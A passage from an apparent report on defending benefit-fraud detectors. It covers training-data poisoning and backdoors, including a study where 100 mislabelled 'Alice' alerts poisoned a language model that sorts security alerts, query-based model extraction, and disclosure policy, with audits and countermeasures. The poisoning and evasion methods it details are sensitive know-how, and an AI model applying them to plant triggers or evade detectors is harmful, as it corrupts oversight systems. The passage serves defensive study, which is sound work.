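That holds only if the missed frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Once attackers have learned which claims pass, the missed frauds are the ones that look most honest. Bourazas and colleagues simulated a similar case, without an attacker, in which the hidden frauds were those whose own details most resembled the unlabelled cases. A model that used only those details had a ROC-AUC of 0.578 on the hidden frauds, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.763 when the frauds were hidden at random. Adding information about links between cases raised the score from 0.578 to 0.721. Links are harder to falsify because a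 firm controls the figures it reports but not the other firms it trades with.

A patient fraud ring can exploit wrong labels without breaking into any system. Suppose 300 claimants in one year name an employer registered within the past 12 months. The agency confirms that 100 of these claims are fraudulent and the other 200 are honest, so the detector learns that a new employer is a warning sign. A ring then sets up shell companies and files 300 small claims, which score below the threshold because small claims have rarely been fraudulent. The agency pays them all and records them as honest.

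The recorded share of fraud among claims with new employers falls from 100 in 300 (33%) to 100 in 600 (17%), while the true share rises to 400 in 600 (67%). After retraining, the detector gives less weight to a new employer, and the ring can try larger claims. A detector that uses the amount and the employer together may learn only that *small* claims with new employers are safe. The ring would then have to raise its amounts gradually.

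Honest cases can also be labelled as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that when a system classifies a case as fraud, nobody verifies the classification. The paper assumes that missed frauds do come to light, as they often do when a cardholder notices a strange payment. At a benefits agency, missed frauds can stay hidden too, because nobody receives a statement for a claim filed in a stolen name. Mistaken flags can also go uncorrected, because some honest claimants give up rather than send more documents. If the agency records those claimants as fraudsters, the next detector will flag more people like them. An attacker who wants to disrupt the programme could create such labels by filing claims that imitate an honest group.

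### What an attacker has to control

Poisoning takes several forms, and they require different kinds of access.

| Form | What the attacker must control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The label, or the check that produces it | An insider closes fraud cases as honest |
| Planted records with correct labels | The contents of some records | A ring files genuine claims from an address it will later use for fraud |
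| Backdoor | Some training records, usually their labels, and a later claim | Every training claim with a certain mark has the label "honest" |
| Tampering with the model | The training process or the finished model | A supplier's employee alters the software |

According to NIST's attack taxonomy (2025), an attacker who controls labels needs only a few false records to change the result for chosen cases. Backdoors that leave the labels correct usually take more records. An attack that makes a detector worse at everything tends to show up in its ordinary performance figures, but one that affects only chosen cases may not. NIST also describes attacks on a whole group, such as all claims that name a new employer. Larger groups require more false records, so small groups are the easiest to attack.

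The pattern that triggers a backdoor can be ordinary, such as a username. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a training set for a language model that sorts security alerts. The researchers added 100 malicious alerts from a user called "Alice", all labelled harmless, to 1,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer who looked at any one of those 100 records would see a wrong label but not the pattern.

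Some labels come from outside the agency. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus products. The researchers poisoned the detectors with files that the antivirus software had mislabelled. They report that the attack worked when Microsoft Defender was the only source of labels. A benefits agency that copies its fraud findings from a single contractor takes a similar risk.

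Estimates of how much poisoning it takes to do harm vary widely. *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of labels at random cut recall from 88% to 47%. In the running example, 5% would be 5,000 wrong labels a month, five times the number of frauds. Missed fraud produces only 200 wrong labels a month, so an attacker would probably need access to the case records to do that much damage.

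Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments, and none of NIST's real cases involves a government fraud detector. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that the attack is rare, because an agency that pays a disguised fraudulent claim and labels it honest doesn't know it has an incident to report.

### Poisoning a bank's detector one payment at a time

The most relevant experiment on fraud comes from Milan, where researchers had earlier tested evasion against bank detectors. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated an attacker who steals from bank customers while the bank keeps retraining its detector. The experiment used two sets of real transfers from one Italian bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. Both contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added synthetic frauds.

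The attacker could watch the transactions of 30 victims and send transfers from their accounts, but could not set any labels. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker tested each planned transfer on a private model, trained on the older data, and lowered the amount until the model accepted it.
2. If the bank flagged a transfer, it protected that victim's account and the attacker lost access to it.
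3. If the bank accepted the transfer, it stored it as legitimate.
4. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks.
5. The attacker sent larger or more frequent transfers from the remaining accounts.

Over the eight-week simulation, an attacker with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342, although the bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

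The false records that caused this were the attacker's accepted transfers, which made up only about 0.01 to 0.02% of all transactions when the attacker had limited knowledge. The frauds missed in the running example make up a share about ten times as large. An agency therefore can't assume that a high volume of honest cases will outweigh an attacker's records, as Lunghi and colleagues argued for card payments.

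Poisoning alone doesn't explain the thefts, though. Each successful transfer also changed the victim's spending history, which the detector used to judge the next transfer. Some transfers would have passed without any retraining. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, but they don't report a run without retraining.

Their countermeasure is a form of adversarial training. The bank takes real transfers, changes the fields a fraudster could control and runs the altered versions through its detector. It then labels the versions the detector misses as fraud and adds them to the training data. The table shows how much attackers with limited knowledge stole when facing four of the six detectors, with the bank retraining every two weeks.

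| Detector | Stolen without the countermeasure | Stolen with it |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €117,000–265,000 | €0–3,000 |
| Random forest | €42,000–105,000 | €0–30,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–310,000 | €22,000–164,000 |
| Active learning (staff label cases the system selects) | €47,000–63,000 | €18,000–61,000 |

The countermeasure worked mainly by catching the first attempt, before any false record entered the data. It was less effective against attackers who got past that point, and in one setting it raised thefts from the active-learning system by 31.89%. The paper's introduction lists this figure as a decrease. The countermeasure also assumes that the bank starts with clean data.

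False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. In the running example, the system would flag 265 to 1,638 more honest people each month, and reviewing them at $50 each would cost an extra $13,000 to $82,000. An agency could reasonably accept the lower figure, but it should compare the higher one with the cost of checking some unflagged claims instead.

Two standard defences did little. Software that removes unusual records from the training data failed because the frauds imitated the victims' normal behaviour. Adversarial training borrowed from image research barely helped, and it increased thefts by 13% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

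Later attackers may do better than these results suggest. In a master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura combined several private models to choose which frauds to send. With partial knowledge of the detector, the attacker was detected at most half the time, while the earlier attack Ventura set out to improve was detected more than 58% of the time in every case.

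### Ten false rows in 2,000

Some newer models need no retraining. They classify each new case by comparing it with a table of labelled examples supplied at the moment of use. In addition to the evasion tests described earlier, Nassiri and colleagues tried to poison two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Each model used a table of 2,000 examples of network traffic, half harmless and half malicious.

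The researchers put an artificial marker in ten of the 2,000 rows and labelled those rows harmless, then added the same marker to malicious traffic. On the first dataset, 95.9% of the marked attacks got past TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% got past TabICL. On the second, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Even with 20% of the rows poisoned, both models classified more than 99.8% of unmarked traffic in the first dataset correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

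To do this, an attacker would have to write false rows and labels into the agency's table, then reproduce the marker in real traffic. The marker was also extreme, setting the chosen fields ten standard deviations above their average. If claimants' stated earnings averaged $40,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, an equivalent marker would be earnings of $240,000. A simple range check would stop such a claim, but a subtler marker might pass.

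XGBoost let through none of the marked attacks, but the researchers trained it on the clean version of the data, so this result doesn't show that conventional models are safer. They cite Pleiter and colleagues, who planted strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

Attackers with less control did much less harm. In one test, the researchers could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even when they picked 20% of the rows for their resemblance to the opposite class. They tested only one way of choosing rows, so another might do more harm. In a cruder attack, they relabelled 20% of the malicious rows as harmless, which left TabPFN-2.5 about 99% accurate on the first dataset but cut TabICL's accuracy to 88%.

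An agency that uses such a model should protect its table of examples as carefully as its code. A false row takes effect as soon as someone saves it, because there is no retraining step at which testers could catch it. At least two people should approve each change, and testers should check the new table before it goes into use.

### Keeping records and labels clean

NIST recommends access controls, data validation and records of where data came from. For the benefits agency, the work could go as follows.

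1. **Record the origin of every case and label.** The record should include who supplied each field, who decided the outcome, when, and on what evidence. The label itself needs at least three values: confirmed fraud, confirmed honest and unknown. A claim that the agency paid without a check is "unknown".
2. **Wait before treating a paid claim as honest.** Identity theft victims may take months to complain, and employers' tax filings arrive late. Confirmed frauds can enter the training data immediately, so the detector still learns about new schemes. The analysts then have to correct for the fact that recent data contains too many frauds.
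3. **Limit the influence of any one source.** The agency can cap how many training records may come from one employer, address, bank account or tax preparer.
4. **Protect the labels from insiders.** A second person should approve any later change, and someone else should recheck a random sample of closed cases.
5. **Test each retrained detector on a protected set.** This is a collection of thoroughly checked cases that the training team can't see or change.
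6. **Keep old detectors, with the data that produced them.** Analysts need them for comparison, and the agency may need one as a replacement if it discovers poisoning.

The cap in the third step would have weakened the attack with shell companies. If the ring used three companies and the agency allowed 20 training records from each, only 60 of the 300 false records would count. The recorded share of fraud among claims with new employers would be 100 in 360, or 28%, instead of 17%. The ring could set up more companies, but each one costs money and leaves another trace.

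The agency should also watch for sudden changes in labels from one source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a 400% jump in favourable ratings from a single region or range of internet addresses. For fraud labels, the equivalent might be a local office that suddenly clears far more flagged claims than usual.

Rechecking labels needs only a modest sample. If an employee has falsely closed 5% of their cases and a colleague rechecks 60 of them at random, the chance of including at least one false closure is 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

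The agency must report results on the protected set for groups of claims as well as overall. Suppose the set contains 400 frauds, 40 of which involve new employers, and the old detector catches 80% of those 40 and 80% of the rest. If a retrained detector misses 20 more of the 40, overall recall falls only from 80% to 75%, which a manager might attribute to chance. Recall for frauds involving new employers falls from 80% to 30%.

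Even a good protected set won't reveal a backdoor if none of its cases contains the attacker's marker. The agency can partly make up for this by running the old and new detectors on last month's claims. Staff should then examine a sample of the claims that the old detector flags and the new one passes, and look for anything those claims have in common.

A stronger way to limit each source's influence is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. NIST lists this among the defences with a mathematical guarantee, because a false record can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it. If 35 of 50 models vote to flag a claim, an attacker would have to change at least ten votes just to reach a tie. If the agency put all claims from one employer into the same part, a ring with three shell companies could change at most three votes.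 But each model would learn from only about 192 of the 9,600 known frauds a year, and would probably be less accurate.

### Data and models from outside

An agency that buys data or a finished model has less control over the first of these steps. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control part of the public datasets that developers use for training. Some backdoors survive when a buyer retrains the last layers of a neural network on clean data. An outside company that handles all the training could build a backdoor into the model's structure.

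Scanning a finished model offers only limited protection. Most of the methods NIST reviews were designed for image models and fixed visual patterns, and some failed against malware detectors trained on poisoned records with correct labels. One general method requires training thousands of extra models to build the scanner. Removing suspicious records from the training data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it than when the attack is small and careful.

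AI assistants are not a reliable way to detect poisoned data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks for which poisoned datasets were available. The agents flagged poisoning in only 6% of 450 runs, and no combination of agent and instructions flagged it in more than 14% of runs. These agents were doing research rather than inspecting data for a government, but the result is a reason not to let an agent approve a dataset by itself.

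The agency should therefore ask where the training data came from, who labelled it and who could change the model. For each file it receives, the agency should also record a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the supplier sent, but not that the supplier trained the model on clean data. The agency still has to test the model on its own protected test set, and repeat the test after every update.

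### The random audit

All these defences depend on knowing which paid claims were fraudulent. The most direct way to find out is a *random audit*, a full check of cases chosen by chance, whatever their score. Reviewers already check the flagged claims in the running example, so the audit can concentrate on the 97,220 that the detector did not flag, 200 of which are fraudulent. If the agency checks 2,000 of them, the expected number of frauds is:

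2,000 × 200 / 97,220 = 4.1

If fraudsters learn to disguise their claims and the number of missed frauds rises to 600, the expected number becomes 12.3. The audit would therefore reveal evasion that does not show up in the agency's other figures.

The count also varies by chance. With 200 missed frauds, the audit will usually find between one and eight, so the agency could investigate whenever it finds nine or more.

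| Frauds missed in the month | Expected in an audit of 2,000 | Chance of finding nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 8.2 | 44% |
| 600 | 12.3 | 86% |

This rule would cause a needless investigation about once every 40 months. It would probably detect a tripling of missed fraud in the first month, and would have an 82% chance of detecting a doubling within three months.

The audit is less precise as an estimate of total losses. If it finds four frauds, the best estimate is 194 missed in the month, but anything from about 50 to 500 is plausible. Over a year, the agency would check 24,000 claims and find about 49 frauds, which would reduce the margin of error to roughly 28%.

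At $50 a check, the audit costs $100,000 a month. If staff complete the checks before payment, they stop four frauds worth $20,000 in total, which reduces the net cost to about $80,000. Evasion that raises missed fraud from 200 to 600 cases a month costs an extra $2 million a month. The audit therefore pays for itself if, once every 25 months, it ends such an attack a month earlier. An agency that expects attacks less often might choose a smaller sample and accept slower detection.

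The audit also burdens about 1,996 honest claimants a month. Staff can reduce that burden by checking employers' and banks' records first and contacting claimants only when something remains unclear. But the check has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, because if an auditor accepts the same forged payslip that the detector missed, the case will keep its wrong label. Software should choose the cases after claimants have filed, and staff should not be able to remove a case from the sample.

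The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used this method. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS selected about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for nearly line-by-line examination, though the number had been falling. The IRS used the results to estimate unpaid tax and to train a risk score that helps it choose other returns for audit. It kept the results of those other audits out of the score's training data.

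That separation protects against the feedback loop. A tax cheat whose return escapes a targeted audit adds no false "honest" label, because returns enter the training data only after being randomly selected and thoroughly examined. The cheat could not arrange to be selected, but if selected, could still corrupt the data by deceiving the examiner.

Henderson and colleagues also tested ways to combine random and targeted audits, using IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave biased estimates of the total unpaid tax. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Their own method selects returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher chance of selection. It then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten returns.

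The benefits agency could do something similar. Suppose 10,000 of its unflagged claims scored just below the threshold and contain 120 of the 200 missed frauds. If it checks a random 1,000 of these and a random 1,000 of the other 87,220, it can expect to find about 13 frauds, rather than the four it would expect from a random 2,000 of all unflagged claims. Suppose it finds 12 in the first group and one in the second. Because it checked one in 10 claims in the first group and about one in 87 in the second, it would estimate 12 × 10 + 1 × 87 = 207 missed frauds.

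However, the single fraud in the low-scoring group accounts for 87 of the 207, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate a great deal. Skilled fraudsters are also likely to be in that group, because they disguise their claims well enough to get low scores. An agency worried about evasion should therefore reserve a substantial part of the audit for low-scoring claims.

The agency should also be cautious about copying the IRS by training only on random audits. In the running example, a year of simple random audits would yield about 49 frauds, too few to train most detectors. Those cases are more useful in the protected set, where the agency can use them to test whether a retrained detector catches frauds that its predecessor missed.

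## Deciding what to disclose about how the detector works

An agency can keep its training data from attackers, but it can't hide its decisions on their claims, because it must pay or refuse each one. It can choose how much more to reveal about each decision, but honest claimants need to know enough to correct a mistake.

### What each reply reveals

A fraudster who gets paid learns that a particular combination of details passed. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the detector, a reviewer or an ordinary eligibility rule could have caused it.

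Payment delays can reveal more about the detector than the final decision does. If an agency pays unflagged claims in three days and reviewed ones in ten, anyone who waits ten days can guess that the detector flagged their claim, even if the reviewer approved it. A fraud ring could use these delays to learn what gets flagged, with no risk to the accomplices if their claims are genuine.

Error messages are the fastest way for fraudsters to learn what the detector accepts. If an online form rejects an unknown employer number as soon as someone types it, a fraudster can test many numbers without filing a claim. The form could instead check only the number's format, which catches most typing errors, and the agency could compare the number with employer records after submission. Letters are slower but may give the reason for a refusal, from which the fraudster can learn which field to change next.

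To extract the model, the attacker records the details of each claim with the agency's reply, then trains a copy on these pairs.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose a detector flags any claim that reaches a secret amount between $0 and $10,000, and that tries are free and independent. A fraudster first claims $5,000. If the detector flags the claim, the trigger is $5,000 or less, and if not, it is higher. The next try goes in the middle of the remaining range. After *n* answers, the width of that range is:

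$10,000 / 2ⁿ

Three answers narrow the range to $1,250, and ten narrow it to $9.77. Three may be enough, since a fraudster who claims the lowest amount in the $1,250 range gives up at most $1,250 per claim.

Real detectors combine many fields, so copying one in full takes many more queries. If the trigger differs for each of ten types of employer in each of 20 regions, finding all 200 triggers takes 2,000 queries. *TabKD*, a 2026 study of copying whole models for tabular data, notes that early methods needed exponentially more queries as the number of inputs grew. A fraud ring, though, needs only one combination that pays well, and it can still find that trigger in ten tries.

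Slow replies help less than they seem to, because a ring with enough identities can test many amounts at once. If each decision takes three weeks, ten tries in sequence take 30 weeks. But the ring could file 31 claims at evenly spaced amounts, then another 31 within the part of the range that contains the trigger. That would narrow the trigger to the same $9.77 range in six weeks. At $200 a claim, the 62 claims would cost $12,400, but the agency would pay some of them. If the trigger is $5,000 and the agency pays every claim below it, the first 31 claims alone bring in $37,500.

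Limits per identity are more useful. If the agency accepts one claim per verified person and bank account, the ring needs 62 of each. Uniform replies remove the clue that delay provides. But in the running example, holding every payment for an extra week to hide which claims went to review would delay 97,020 honest, unflagged claimants a month. A fixed weekly payment day would hide short reviews with less delay.

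Random audits make the fraudster's results less reliable, because a claim below the trigger might still go to review. The audit of 2,000 unflagged claims described earlier covers about 2% of them. If five of the fraudster's ten tries are below the trigger, the chance that the audit selects none of the five is 0.98⁵, or 90%. The fraudster can also repeat any try that led to a review. Random audits therefore do little to hide a threshold, though they are a good way to find missed fraud.

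### How well attackers can copy a model

The best evidence on extraction with a realistic number of queries comes from *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack on five common types of model, including decision trees and random forests, using six public datasets. The attack could make 100 queries on the smallest dataset and 1,000 on each of the others. It tried varied inputs, then used a halving search like the one above to find points where the model's answer changed. The copies agreed with the originals on 80% of new cases on average, ranging from 50% to 98%.

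A claimant would probably do worse than the attacker in the experiment, who received exact probabilities from the models, knew which type of model to copy and had examples similar to its training data. In a separate test of a simpler attack, Magara and colleagues gave the attacker examples from fewer than half of the categories that the model had to distinguish, and agreement fell by about 27 percentage points.

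Agreement, like accuracy, is also misleading when fraud is rare. A "copy" that never flagged anything would agree with the detector in the running example 97% of the time. None of the six datasets concerns fraud, so the study can't show how many claims a ring would need to copy a detector. It suggests that useful copying may take hundreds of answers rather than millions, and some rings file hundreds of claims.

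Exact scores make a detector much easier to copy. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 20 fields by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Each exact score gives the attacker one equation in the 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned enough information for attackers to copy simple models efficiently, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The earlier advice to keep exact face-match scores inside the agency therefore also applies to claim scores.

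How much an explanation helps attackers depends on what it contains. Magara and colleagues tested rankings of the fields that most influenced each prediction, and found that attackers did no better on average with the rankings than by choosing fields at random. One explanation tool also revealed the cut-off points it used to divide each field into ranges. These cut-off points improved agreement by up to 41 percentage points, but attackers usually did as well with ones calculated from their own data.

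*Counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have altered the result, are more dangerous. A letter that says "we would have paid a claim below $4,210" immediately reveals the threshold that the halving search needs ten tries to approximate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, lists methods that used counterfactuals to recover decision trees and linear models exactly. These methods rely on software that returns precise counterfactuals on request. Magara and colleagues point out that real services rarely meet the conditions for the attack on decision trees.

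### The case for secrecy

Miller argues that every denial letter explaining a flag gives criminals a data point they can use to copy the detector. She accepts that due process requires agencies to give reasons, but wants them to review how much their notices reveal about the features that triggered a flag.

She cites no case of a ring using letters this way. The experiments support her concern about exact cut-offs more than a concern about naming the main reason. But they don't show that naming a reason is harmless, because the attackers in them already had exact probabilities. A fraudster who otherwise learns only "paid" or "refused" might gain more from being told the reason.

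Many agencies withhold far more than Miller proposes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports made over 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries for its work on welfare fraud detection. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that authorities typically resisted, either saying that disclosure would increase fraud or seeking to protect proprietary technology. Only the first reason concerns the programme's security.

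### Two Dutch cases

The Dutch government used the security argument to defend SyRI, a system that linked public records to find people worth investigating for benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. Each sign of risk added points, and a total above a cut-off could lead to a "risk report", which the authorities could keep for up to two years without telling the person.

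The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the state withheld the model and its risk indicators even from the court, because citizens who knew them could adjust their conduct. The state described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify this.

The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud could justify some intrusion into private life, but ruled that the law lacked adequate safeguards and violated the right to privacy. The judges found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. They also couldn't tell whether the model discriminated against poor people or immigrants, a particular concern because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

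The ruling leaves some room for secrecy. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate for it. A government could therefore argue for keeping a model confidential if an independent body had full access to it and people could learn that the system had flagged them. Human Rights Watch (2020) read the ruling more strictly, taking it to mean that the court was not persuaded of the need to hide how the model worked.

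From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the model fed 315 inputs into 500 decision trees. Journalists took nearly two years to get the code, the list of inputs and the model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. Agencies should check files for hidden data before publishing them.

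The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If checking 100 random cases found 10 violations, checking 100 cases chosen by the model would find 15. The journalists also found that the model rated women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch as higher risks. The city's code included a test for some of these differences, but staff had not used it.

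Supporters of disclosure see the case as evidence that secrecy can do more to shield a bad detector from criticism than to prevent fraud. Much of what the journalists learned would be of little use to a cheat. Recipients can't change their age, and caseworkers wrote many of the assessments that the model used. But recipients could more easily influence some inputs, such as how often they had emailed the city.

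Rotterdam had stopped using the model before it agreed to release it in 2022, so the release couldn't show whether recipients would have exploited a model in use. Supporters of secrecy can fairly point this out, but it doesn't justify the secrecy while the model was running. External auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that a full account was published six years after the model was introduced.

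### A right to an explanation

In a case about credit, the EU's highest court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, C-203/22. People must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If a firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law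 can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

Under the ruling, people have a right to a useful explanation, but not automatically to the code. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so a benefits agency could argue that it doesn't apply because a flag only sends a case to a person. The Hague court did not decide whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision, but it found that a report significantly affected the person concerned.

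The court's suggestion about different data conflicts with security because it describes a counterfactual explanation. An agency can reduce the conflict by separating the reason for a flag from the reason for a refusal. The detector might flag a claim because of its filing time and a new bank account, and the reviewer might then refuse it because the employer says the claimant never worked there. The refusal letter should state what the employer said and how to challenge it. An honest claimant can respond with a contract or bank statements, while a fraudster learns little about how the detector combines its fields. If the system refuses claims without a reviewer, the score is the reason for the refusal, and the agency has to explain more of it.

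Vague letters can also cause honest people to lose payments they are due. In the running example, the detector flags 1,980 honest people a month. If 10% of them give up because they don't understand what the agency wants, and each loses a $5,000 payment, they lose $990,000 in total. A clearer letter that halved the number who gave up would get 99 people the $495,000 they were due. The extra fraud would equal that sum only if the letter helped 99 more fraudulent claims succeed each month, which would cut the detector's recall from 80% to about 70%. An agency could test clearer letters on a random group of claimants and measure both effects.

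### When people respond to the rule

Researchers call this kind of problem *strategic classification*. The standard model, from Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015), is a game between a Jury, which sets a rule, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can pay to change their data. If *f*(*x′*) is 1 when the agency pays a claim with details *x′* and 0 when it doesn't, a claimant whose true details are *x* chooses *x′* to maximise:

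*L* × *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *L* is the payment and *c* is the cost of changing the details. The Jury wants a rule that gives the right answer after people have changed their details.

Suppose a benefit worth $5,000 requires six months of work, and faking each extra month on a payslip costs $1,000. If the agency accepts payslips as proof, anyone who has worked for at least one month can afford to fake the rest. The agency could respond by requiring payslips for 11 months. Only people who had really worked for at least six months could then afford to meet the requirement. But honest people who had worked for between six and 11 months would have to forge payslips to get a benefit they were entitled to. The agency would do better to keep the six-month requirement and make faking harder by comparing payslips with the employer's tax filings. It can publish that rule without losing much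 security.

Calculating the best rule is hard in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that for arbitrary costs, finding even a near-optimal rule can take an impractical amount of computing. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows a similar difficulty in finding a rule that is only better than its close alternatives. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that partial disclosure is also computationally hard to optimize when an agency must choose which list of possible rules to reveal, one of which is real. No general formula can determine what officials should publish, but these are worst-case results, and an agency with a few well-understood fields may still find a good answer.

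Disclosure can also benefit the organisation that makes the decision. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies broad conditions under which a firm gains from publishing its algorithm. One possible reason is that some people respond by improving what the rule is meant to measure. If an agency announces that it compares stated earnings with tax records, some claimants will report their earnings more accurately. Other responses are gaming, as when a fraudster files at noon instead of 3 a.m., which changes the record but makes him no more entitled to the money.

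### Which disclosures help cheats

Legal scholars have tried to turn this distinction into practical tests. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a series of moves and countermoves. An algorithm uses *proxies*, measurable signs of something it can't observe directly. People change their behaviour to look better on those proxies, and the operator adjusts the algorithm in response. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that the law has no clear policy on when such gaming is acceptable, and that the effects of gaming on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom can conflict.

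Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, examine when disclosure makes gaming possible. They ask how closely a proxy is tied to what the decision should depend on, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. They conclude that blanket claims about gaming are overblown.

The answers to their questions differ by field in the running example. The filing time is only loosely connected with fraud, anyone can change it, and changing it could get a false claim paid, so the agency has good reason to hide how much the detector relies on it. Earnings confirmed by an employer are closely connected with eligibility and hard to alter without an accomplice, so disclosing that check does little harm. The age of a bank account falls in between, because a fraud ring that waits before filing loses time and uses up accounts.

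The tests work less well for organised rings, because a ring can pay to get past checks on some fields that an individual can't change. If the agency announces that it checks the owner's name on a bank account, a ring may start opening accounts in its victims' names. The agency might still disclose the check, since the ring would probably discover it after a few refusals and would have to pay more for each attempt.

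Van den Boom argues in *The right to game AI-systems* that gaming can be a legitimate way to contest decisions in areas such as welfare. This is persuasive when a model penalises something irrelevant. If a detector treated frequent emails as suspicious, an honest claimant who telephoned instead would be avoiding an error in the model. The argument is much less persuasive for a claimant who invents an employer. An agency worried about the first kind of gaming should consider removing the irrelevant field from the model rather than keeping it secret.

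An insider or a supplier can also leak secret rules, so an agency should be able to change its thresholds quickly. The choices below suit a benefits agency whose staff review flagged claims before refusing them. "Assessors" are independent experts who examine the system in confidence.

| Information | Who may see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everyone | The public can judge whether the system is justified, and a fraudster gains nothing useful |
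| Data sources | Everyone, by category; claimants can also see and correct their own records | People can find errors, and records held by other institutions are hard to fake |
| Error rates | Everyone for false positives, including differences between groups; assessors for missed fraud by type | The public can judge accuracy and fairness without giving fraudsters a list of weak points |
| Reasons for one decision | The claimant; the appeal body also sees the full file | The claimant needs the facts behind a refusal to challenge it |
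| Field weights | Assessors, regulators and courts | Weights show a fraudster which changes matter most, but outsiders must be able to check them for discrimination |
| Thresholds | The few staff who set them, assessors, regulators and courts | An exact threshold gives fraudsters a target; the agency can publish how many people it flags instead |
| Code | Assessors, regulators and courts; the public once the agency retires the model, if its successor works differently | Experts can find faults while the model is in use, and later publication allows wider scrutiny |

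## Running the system while it is under attack

Some attackers will eventually find claims that get past the detector, however little the agency discloses. The staff who run the detector then have to notice the attack, keep reviewing claims during it and repair the damage afterwards.

### Why the dashboard improves

In the earlier example, evasion halves the number of frauds the detector catches, and total flags fall from 2,780 to 2,380 a month. Reviewers finish sooner and the queue shrinks. Precision is the only figure that gets worse, dropping from 29% to 17%. A manager who tries to restore precision by raising the threshold will let even more fraud through.

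Operators can use a control group to tell evasion from a real fall in fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also review a random sample of requests, and in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as that sample. A real fall in fraud should reduce the share of fraudulent requests in both groups, while evasion should reduce it only among the requests the model selects.

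Other signals also work when the detector has failed. The delays below are rough estimates for a benefits agency.

| Signal | Usual delay | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of near-identical claims | Hours to days | A ring that spaces out and varies its claims |
| Disagreement between detectors | Same day, if someone compares them | A disguise that fools both |
| Random audit | Weeks | Forgeries that also fool the auditors |
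| Victims' reports | Weeks to a year | Invented identities, which have no victim to complain |
| Confirmed losses | Months to years | Cases that nobody investigates |

In early summer 2020, during the pandemic, Californians' applications to a new federal programme for self-employed workers jumped, while applications for the regular state benefit did not. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), reports that the state's Employment Development Department identified a high level of suspected fraud in July and August and took steps to limit it in September. Comparing the programmes was useful because the pandemic had also caused a huge rise in honest claims.

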